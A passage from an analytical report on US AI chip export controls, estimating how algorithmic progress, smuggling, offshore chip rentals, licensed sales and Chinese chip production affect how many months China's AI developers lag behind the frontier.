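Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To distinguish gains due to extra compute from gains due to better methods, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family shared a training recipe but differed in compute. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*) raised a model's score by 0.168 points on average. Among the most capable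 models, better methods added about 0.297 points a year at constant compute. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That estimate rests on 12 Llama models, and it varies considerably by model family. The full range ran from no saving to a 50-fold saving per year. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9-fold per year. Most of the authors work at Epoch AI and the others at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

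The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a higher estimate the same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper used a simpler method. For each test score, it identified the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least training compute, then measured how quickly that amount fell. The median across the scores was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

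One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had made later models look more efficient than they were. When the author reran the numbers without them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the objection. Two other objections still stand. Newer models may be tuned to do well on popular tests, and they often use more compute to answer each question, which the method does not count.

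Which of these estimates belongs in the formula depends on whether the follower can train on the outputs of the leader's models. MIRI measured how quickly other developers reproduce a capability once someone has shown it is possible, which is what the formula needs, but its figure includes models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Ho and colleagues left out models known to have been trained that way. Using b = 16 therefore partly assumes that copying from the leader will stay possible, and whether it will is a dispute about the third premise, not the first.

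The table keeps a = 2.5 and shows the lag in months for three gaps.

| Yearly saving, *b* | Gap of 5.3 | Gap of 7.2 | Gap of 11 | Added by each doubling | Gap needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (older estimate) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 4.1 | 56 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 7 | 9 | 11 | 3.1 | 225 |
| 16 (MIRI, median) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2.3 | 1,600 |
| 60 (MIRI, weighted average) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.7 | 22,500 |

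Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag considerably, but the logarithm limits the effect. Making *b* 20 times larger cuts the lag by only 60%. Across the table, a compute gap of plausible size produces a lag of between four months and a little over a year. In every row, a lag of several years would require a compute gap far larger than anyone has reported.

The choice of *a* matters in the same way, because the formula uses only the product of *a* and *b*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which is slightly faster growth than *a* = 2.5. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a follower could also increase its compute fivefold each year, a gap of 5.3 would mean a lag of about seven months, even with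 *b* = 3.

The formula may understate the lag. It assumes that better methods help small and large developers equally, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses experiments in which a better method helped more at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design on very small training runs and 26 times less on runs 30 times larger. If that pattern continues, a developer short of compute gets less out of each new method. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and frontier models need tens of millions of times more. The same article puts overall progress at about 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50, and suggests that most of it may come from better data.

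### Old capabilities spread while the frontier moves

Cheaper training helps the leader as well as the follower. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance each year.

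In one model, performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where *i* is the money spent, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. Export controls mainly affect f_h, because a buyer who has to use weaker or smuggled chips gets fewer operations for the same money.

Suppose the leader has 5.3 times the follower's compute, methods improve threefold each year, and neither side ever gets another chip. The follower matches the leader's present model after ln 5.3 / ln 3 = 1.5 years. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown 5.3 times, so the ratio is unchanged. As long as methods keep improving and spreading, even a complete chip embargo only delays the follower from reaching any given capability.

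How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute capability or from its capability relative to other models. If a model is strong enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the leader's newer model does not remove that danger, although it may help with defences. In cybersecurity, relative capability may matter more. Pilz and colleagues note that the leader can use a stronger model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They add that even a small advantage can bring large rewards when two systems compete directly.

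The leader keeps its advantage only if better performance remains useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. When a technology reaches a ceiling like this, the access effect continues and the performance effect fades, so followers catch up. This is one way to describe the worlds in Sullivan and Feldman's framework where AI levels off. In those worlds, a compute advantage would still let the leader run more copies of an equally good model.

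### When the leader grows faster or keeps its methods private

The formula still works when the two sides' compute grows at different rates, as long as R is the gap on the day the leader reaches a capability and *a* is the follower's growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. If a leader keeps that pace while the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap widens by a factor of 1.6 a year. With b = 3, each year of widening adds nearly three months to the lag.

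In 2022 the controls moved from a sliding scale, which keeps R and the lag about the same, to a fixed limit, under which both grow. That growth can be roughly estimated. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. If a rival could buy only chips of a fixed performance, and the other side bought the same number of the newest chips, the gap in computing power between their new purchases would double about every 17 months. Once those purchases made up most of each side's stock, every doubling would add about four months of lag.

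Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that a recent change in the US rules reduced the performance gap between unrestricted and restricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The national compute gap should shrink much less, because China already has several kinds of chips and can use more of them to make up for lower speed.

Secrecy adds to the lag too. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind its GPT-2 model, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expected methods to spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. If each improvement reaches the follower *d* years late, the follower's methods are worse by a factor of bᵈ, and the formula becomes

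lag in years = (ln R + d × ln b) / ln(ab).

With b = 3, keeping methods secret for six months adds about 3.3 months to the lag. With b = 16, it adds 4.5 months, nearly as much as a compute gap of 5.3 does. So when methods improve faster, a lead in chips adds less to the lag and a lead in know-how adds more. The Bucy report similarly ranked know-how above hardware in 1976, though for quite different reasons.

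### New supply and installed chips

Because a control leaves a rival with the chips it already has, it takes time to change R. Suppose a rival's stock would have grown 2.5 times a year and a new control blocks half of the chips it would have bought. At about four months per doubling, the delay builds up like this:

| Time since the control began | Rival's stock compared with no control | Approximate delay |
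|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 2 months |
| 2 years | 58% | 3 months |
| 3 years | 53% | just under 4 months |
| Long run | 50% | 4 months |

The effect on finished models comes later still, since a developer needs months to train and test each one. A rival that expects a control can also stockpile chips before it takes effect. So a strong Chinese model released soon after a new rule is poor evidence that the rule has failed.

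Old chips lose their importance quickly when the industry grows this fast. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, about two thirds of the compute at year's end was less than a year old. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, from 2022, had fallen below 10% of the company's AI revenue by the start of 2026. For the same reason, a government that relaxes its controls can lose several years of gains within a year or two.

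The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so three million of them arriving at once would have multiplied the Chinese total by 2.5 and cut the lag by five or six months. They would have made less difference if they had arrived over a year in which China was also adding other chips.

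### Training, experiments and inference

The formula treats compute as one quantity, but a developer must divide it between training its main models, running experiments and serving users. The formula fits training best, although a developer can protect a big training run from a shortage by giving it a larger share of the available chips or running it for longer.

A company short of compute will probably cut experiments first, because customers notice a slow or unreliable service at once, while the effect of running fewer experiments appears later, as fewer discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. The team found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest improvements, and could not simply work them out on small models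 and scale them up. If so, a follower short of chips will find fewer new methods of its own and depend more on those the leader publishes or leaks. It could then stay close behind the leader but struggle to overtake it.

A service needs more compute for inference as it becomes popular. A developer without enough chips can ration use, raise prices or offer a smaller model. It can also publish the weights so that other companies can run the model on their own chips. This may be partly why several Chinese developers publish theirs, though they also have commercial reasons. A shortage of inference compute limits how widely a country can use a model it has already built, so the controls may affect its economy even when its best model is only a few months behind.

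### Has reasoning loosened the link?

The most direct challenge to the first premise is that developers now improve models without much larger pre-training runs. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that returns from pre-training seemed to be diminishing while models that reason before answering kept improving. He named US chip controls among the policies that depend on progress coming from larger pre-training runs. Some later evidence supports him. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study was a reasoning model.

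In terms of the formula, this is mostly an argument for a higher *b*, which shortens the lag without removing it. Reasoning models also need compute, but at other stages. Some developers now spend heavily on post-training, and a model that reasons at length uses many more chips for each question. A country with a fifth of the leader's chips can generate a fifth as many long answers, however good its model is. Caputo's objection is therefore stronger against rules that count training operations, such as the abandoned American control on weights, than against limits on chips, because training and answering questions both require chips.

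The objection is stronger when a rival needs only a few answers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites research in which a language model developed working software exploits for about $24 each. At that price, a chip shortage would hardly restrain an intelligence agency that already had a capable model. The agency would get the computing it needed, as the Soviet missile programme did, and other users would go short.

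## Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

The lag formula depends on the compute a rival can use, including chips that Washington never meant it to have. Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips. Smugglers bring some of them into China, Chinese developers rent others in data centres abroad, and the US government has at times let Nvidia sell China weaker or older models. If these routes supply enough chips, they cast doubt on the second premise of the case for delay, that controls cut the compute a rival has.

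### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling AI chips usually takes two steps. A company outside China orders servers and lies about who will use them, and brokers then sell them inside China, where it is legal to trade chips that are subject to American export controls. Prosecutors mostly see the first step, and journalists in China the second. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the size of the trade using evidence from both steps.

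For its first estimate, Epoch AI compiled public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For its second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely number of chips each sold in a year, and got about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, which is the basis for the earlier figure of a third of Chinese compute.

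Two other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
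|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Zakaria | Based on the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. Epoch AI's other method depends on a guess about what share of smuggling comes to light. Its central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be far larger if the true share were 10% than if it were 80%, and Epoch AI says it can't tell from the evidence which is closer.

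Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since a smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia but has less reason to deceive those in China. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips through this route alone, though careless record-keeping could account for some of it.

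Searches of public documents turn up far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS believes these figures almost certainly understate the trade. Still, the estimates in the hundreds of thousands rest largely on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

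### What is alleged and what is proven

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department has accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them to brokers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, which is only part of the total. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went there, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion did. These allegations are unproven, and a court may find that the true amount was smaller or that the defendants are not guilty. The best-established case on Epoch AI's list is a much smaller one, in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that the company Hao Global is believed to have got into China.

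The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to interpret because part of its business was legal. PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the company. Megaspeed told Nvidia that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was a major customer, and in November 2023 it joined a partner programme that gave it priority access to new chips. It brought servers to Malaysia and rented computing to Alibaba, which the rules allowed, but some of the servers allegedly went on to a company in Shanghai in breach of those rules. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful.

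Estimates of how many chips it diverted differ widely:

- Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors up to November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 are missing, which does not prove that they are in China.
- Filings in China that Bloomberg reviewed list 74 servers with restricted chips at a Shanghai facility linked to the same circle of people, as Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* recounts. At eight processors to a server, the usual number, that is about 600 chips.
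- The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, had helped move 240,000 chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*.

The filings are the strongest of these as evidence of chips inside China, but they cover the fewest chips. The report that gives the figure of 240,000 also put the network's purchases at $7.5 billion. At $31,000 a chip, that sum would buy almost exactly 240,000, so the figure may count everything the network bought, including chips that stayed in Malaysia.

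The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. The two Huangs are not related, and Beijing denies the spying allegations. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, the same day the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed*. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. In a separate case, Singapore has charged the businessman Li Ming and others with deceiving a server supplier. The Wall Street Journal reported that Li was closely involved in Megaspeed, but the charges do not name the company, and his trial is pending.

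Blacklisting one company may not end the trade. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed's team had moved to a new firm, Novagate Cloud, and that one of Novagate's Malaysian units received at least $300 million of equipment with Nvidia chips in the first five months of 2026 (The Insider, *Фигурант расследования о скам-центрах в Камбодже связан с поставками чипов Nvidia*). Importing chips into Malaysia was not itself a violation, so the shipments do not prove that Novagate smuggled anything. But they suggest that Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed from June 2025 did not stop the people behind Megaspeed from getting chips.

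Claims about which chips Chinese laboratories trained on are weaker still. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a November 2026 post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Nvidia is not allowed to sell these chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, to China. Even if DePue is right, the laboratories could have rented them legally abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, similarly accused Moonshot in July of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

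Many Chinese buyers can still get banned chips by paying smugglers more. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge, so a fixed budget buys between half and two thirds as many chips. By the lag formula, that would delay a developer who relied entirely on smuggled chips by two to four months. But the supply is limited. Epoch AI's median estimate is that all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 made up only about 3% of the world's AI compute. A university that wants a few servers may only have to pay more, but a laboratory that wants 100,000 chips in one building probably faces something closer to a ban.

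### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the risk and mark-up of smuggled chips by renting chips in a foreign data centre. It could send its data and code there, train the model and copy the weights home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that this was legal even in data centres inside the United States. It also describes more than $21 billion of investment by large cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it to serve Chinese customers who have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

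Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. As the Carnegie Endowment suggests, Chinese firms probably avoid American data centres because they know Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that offshore training has risen steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted a chip that Nvidia had been selling to China legally. The restriction seems to have shifted some demand from legal purchases to chips rented abroad.

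The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants tighter controls. Singh reports that IFP expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, those shares reflect an estimate that rentals will grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s to 2.8 million while China's total grows from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity.

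ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share in November 2026 lower, at about a fifth. Its estimate of the rented pool, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, is close to IFP's, so the two appear to disagree mainly about how many other chips China has. In April ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third, so its estimate has been unstable. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, and ChinaTalk estimates they supply about a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models.

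Nearly all the foreign capacity that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk identifies the tenants partly by inference. DayOne, a data-centre company in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one firm with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

### The November 2026 rule

According to the Carnegie Endowment, BIS could already restrict rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had not done so. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it did not become law. The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 instead controls the supply of chips to the data centres that rent them out.

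A supplier needs a licence once it knows that a data centre provides, or intends to provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The training run in the first section's example took 16,000 such chips about 65 days, and would take 760 of them nearly four years. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster among connected buildings. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a licence is needed, as Legal 500 explains.

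The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS will review data-centre applications case by case, but has not said what factors it will consider. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days (until 17 February 2027) to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip exports.

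The rule therefore caps volume, but an official can raise the cap for a particular data centre. It is still unclear how tight the cap will be. The rule exempts computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which video to show next. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether chips are ranking videos or training a language model. For now, the rule also excludes data centres inside the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* had already noted that nobody knows how much Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers.

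ChinaTalk estimates that each extra tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay Chinese frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six months in its title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half. But this is a delay in reaching a given amount of compute, and ChinaTalk says that its model does not measure capability. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, a six-month delay in compute translates into a delay in capability of

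6 × ln 2.5 / ln 7.5 ≈ 2.7 months.

### Can a landlord watch and cut off a tenant?

Some people prefer renting to selling because a data-centre operator keeps control of the chips. It can see how much computing each customer uses and end the service if the customer breaks the rules or relations with China deteriorate. Neither Nvidia nor the US government can easily monitor a chip's use or shut it off once it is in Shanghai. In early November 2026, for example, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

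The main reply is that an operator who cuts off a customer can't take back a model the customer has already trained. The customer can copy the weights home in a file, so a cut-off helps only if it comes before training ends. Monitoring also depends on the operator's willingness to do it, and a foreign operator with a seven-year contract and one dominant customer has little incentive to report that customer to the US government. Megaspeed, which rented servers to Alibaba, was itself accused of diverting servers. If the allegations are true, its legal rental business gave it a reason to buy them.

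The argument for renting is strongest for American-owned data centres in the United States, where the government has legal powers and the operator has a lot to lose. Chinese firms seem to avoid these data centres, but may have to use them if the new rule stays as it is. That would let Washington see more of Chinese training, but it would also give Chinese developers some of the compute that the rule is meant to keep from them.

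Remote-access controls do not eliminate demand for compute, and critics argue that a government can only move it elsewhere, the technology site Gear Live reports. But a customer turned away in Johor still has to find another data centre with suitable chips. US jurisdiction extends to nearly all advanced chips, so the alternatives are mostly smuggling, American data centres and Chinese-made processors, each of which has limits.

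### Chips that Washington agrees to sell

After the October 2023 rule restricted exports of the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Their combined arithmetic speed equalled that of only 224,000 H100s, though the H20 may be better than the H100 at inference, where speed often depends more on memory.

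The H20 was expensive for training. China spent nearly $18 billion on H20s, according to Epoch AI. That comes to about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's case list implies that an H100 in a server cost about $25,000 before any smuggler's mark-up. A smuggled H100, even at double the normal price, was therefore cheaper for training than the equivalent in legal H20s. This may help explain why smuggling continued while Nvidia was selling chips to China legally. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

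President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% payment from the seller, as *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* describes. On the same day, the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, its case against a US-based network that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the H200 decision overshadowed the case.

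The licence terms that BIS published in January 2026 cap total shipments of a chip to China at half the shipments of equivalent chips to American users. Exporters must certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) explains that the buyer must also prevent resale and unauthorised remote use by third parties. Each customer can reportedly buy no more than 75,000 chips, which is still enough to finish the 65-day training run from the first section in about two weeks.

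The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. One CNAS estimate put Nvidia's US sales of the H200 at around two million, half of which would also be about one million.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would earn the revenue, argues that selling China more chips benefits the United States. One argument for selling older chips is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software and gives them less reason to switch to Chinese processors. Legal sales could also take business from smugglers. If Nvidia passed the whole 25% payment on to its customers, prices would rise by about a third, which is less than a smuggler's mark-up of 50% to 100%. Epoch AI notes that lifting the H20 restriction appeared to reduce grey-market demand at first. But buyers who want Blackwells can't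 buy them under an H200 licence.

Opponents reply that calling the H200 "older" is misleading. In December 2025, when Trump made his decision, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation, including all of the top seven, according to the Institute for Progress. The policy could also set a precedent for newer chips. Trump had considered allowing sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, but less than 4 times as much if Washington approved the B30A.

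Few H200s seem to have reached China so far. Singh wrote in mid-November 2026 that Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market, which suggests that hundreds of thousands had not arrived. But Chinese companies want the chip. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Beijing's discouragement may matter less, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool. The H200 policy is formally a volume cap, but both governments have kept sales well below it.

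### How many months the three routes cost

If smuggled, rented and licensed chips together double Chinese developers' compute, they halve the compute gap and, at the growth rates used earlier, shorten the lag by about four months.

A reasonable guess is that smuggled and rented chips together double China's compute. Smuggled chips made up about a third of Chinese compute at the end of 2025, and rented chips about a fifth or a quarter in late 2026. These shares can't simply be added because they come from different dates and totals, but a combined share of around half is plausible. IFP expects chips designed in the United States to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027. If China lost all of them, its compute would fall by a factor of 2.9, though it bought some of them legally before the rules changed.

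| Chips the rival would lose | Share of its compute | Months lost, methods improving 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, IFP estimate for end of 2026 | 25% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled, Epoch AI median for end of 2025 | 33% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Routes that double its compute | 50% | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| All American designs, IFP forecast for 2027 | 65% | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

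Heffernan reports a similar estimate from IFP, which calculates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers did not learn from the outputs of American models. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds just over three months.

Closing these routes would not immediately restore the lost months of delay, since smuggled chips already in China will keep running. A data centre in Johor could disconnect a Chinese tenant the same day. But a data centre that ignores the February deadline risks only its supply of future chips, and it may decide that a customer with years left on its contract is worth more than those chips.

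## Chips made in China, and whether controls speed them up

Chinese developers smuggle and rent American chips because Chinese companies cannot yet make enough good ones. If they could, American chip controls would lose nearly all their value. China is still far from that point at the end of 2026, but some critics argue that the controls are helping it get there sooner.

### What counts as an adequate supply

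A country has an adequate supply if its developers can train and run models on its own chips about as soon as they could with unlimited access to foreign ones. That depends on more than the speed of the best chip. An AI chip combines dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). More dies cannot make up for missing memory, so the number of chips a company can finish is at most

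the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

The compute that developers get from those chips is

number of chips × rated speed × share of the rated speed that the software achieves.

These factors multiply, so moderate shortfalls in each produce a large one overall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will have on average about a seventh of the rated speed of Nvidia's. Huawei's output of compute would therefore be about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, before accounting for its weaker software.

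It is fairer to compare Chinese chip production with Chinese demand than with Nvidia's output, because Nvidia supplies most of the world. At the end of 2025 China had the equivalent of about two million H100s. To grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the rate used in the lag formula, it would have to add three million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 and assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production. This implies about 1.1 million from all Chinese companies, a little over a third of what China would need.

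### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published roadmaps, by the number he expected them to make. He assumed Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027.

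The 4% and 2% figures come from a deliberately generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. (McGuire gives about 5% for 2026 elsewhere in the paper.) In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

Of McGuire's two cases, the generous one was closer for 2025. It put Huawei's output that year at 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI later arrived at the same number. For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's two cases. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's compute at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of its uncertainty range.

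In September 2026, Huawei announced that the Ascend 960, which should be twice as powerful as this year's Ascend 950, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. McGuire had assumed Huawei would make only 950s in 2027. If all four million chips in his generous case were 960s, Huawei's share would be about 4% instead of 2%. That is an upper limit, since a new chip takes time to reach full production.

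Bernstein Research, an investment research firm, is much more optimistic about Chinese production. It projects that the Chinese-made share of China's AI chips will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and that production capacity will exceed demand by 2028, Forkast reports. The first projection is compatible with McGuire's, because a small industry can hold a large share of a market that imports little. The second is harder to reconcile with what Chinese companies report. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has ruled out large-scale exports of AI chips for now because domestic demand exceeds the company's supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

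### SMIC's process and yields

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, is Huawei's main manufacturing partner. It has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints circuits with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and draws coarser lines. SMIC gets finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and more error-prone. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030, because TSMC will keep improving too.

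SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work, but a simple model shows why the size of a die matters. If defects fall at random on a wafer (the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts dies), then

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, would have a yield of 18%. A 400-square-millimetre die, as in the Ascend 950, would have a yield of 35%.

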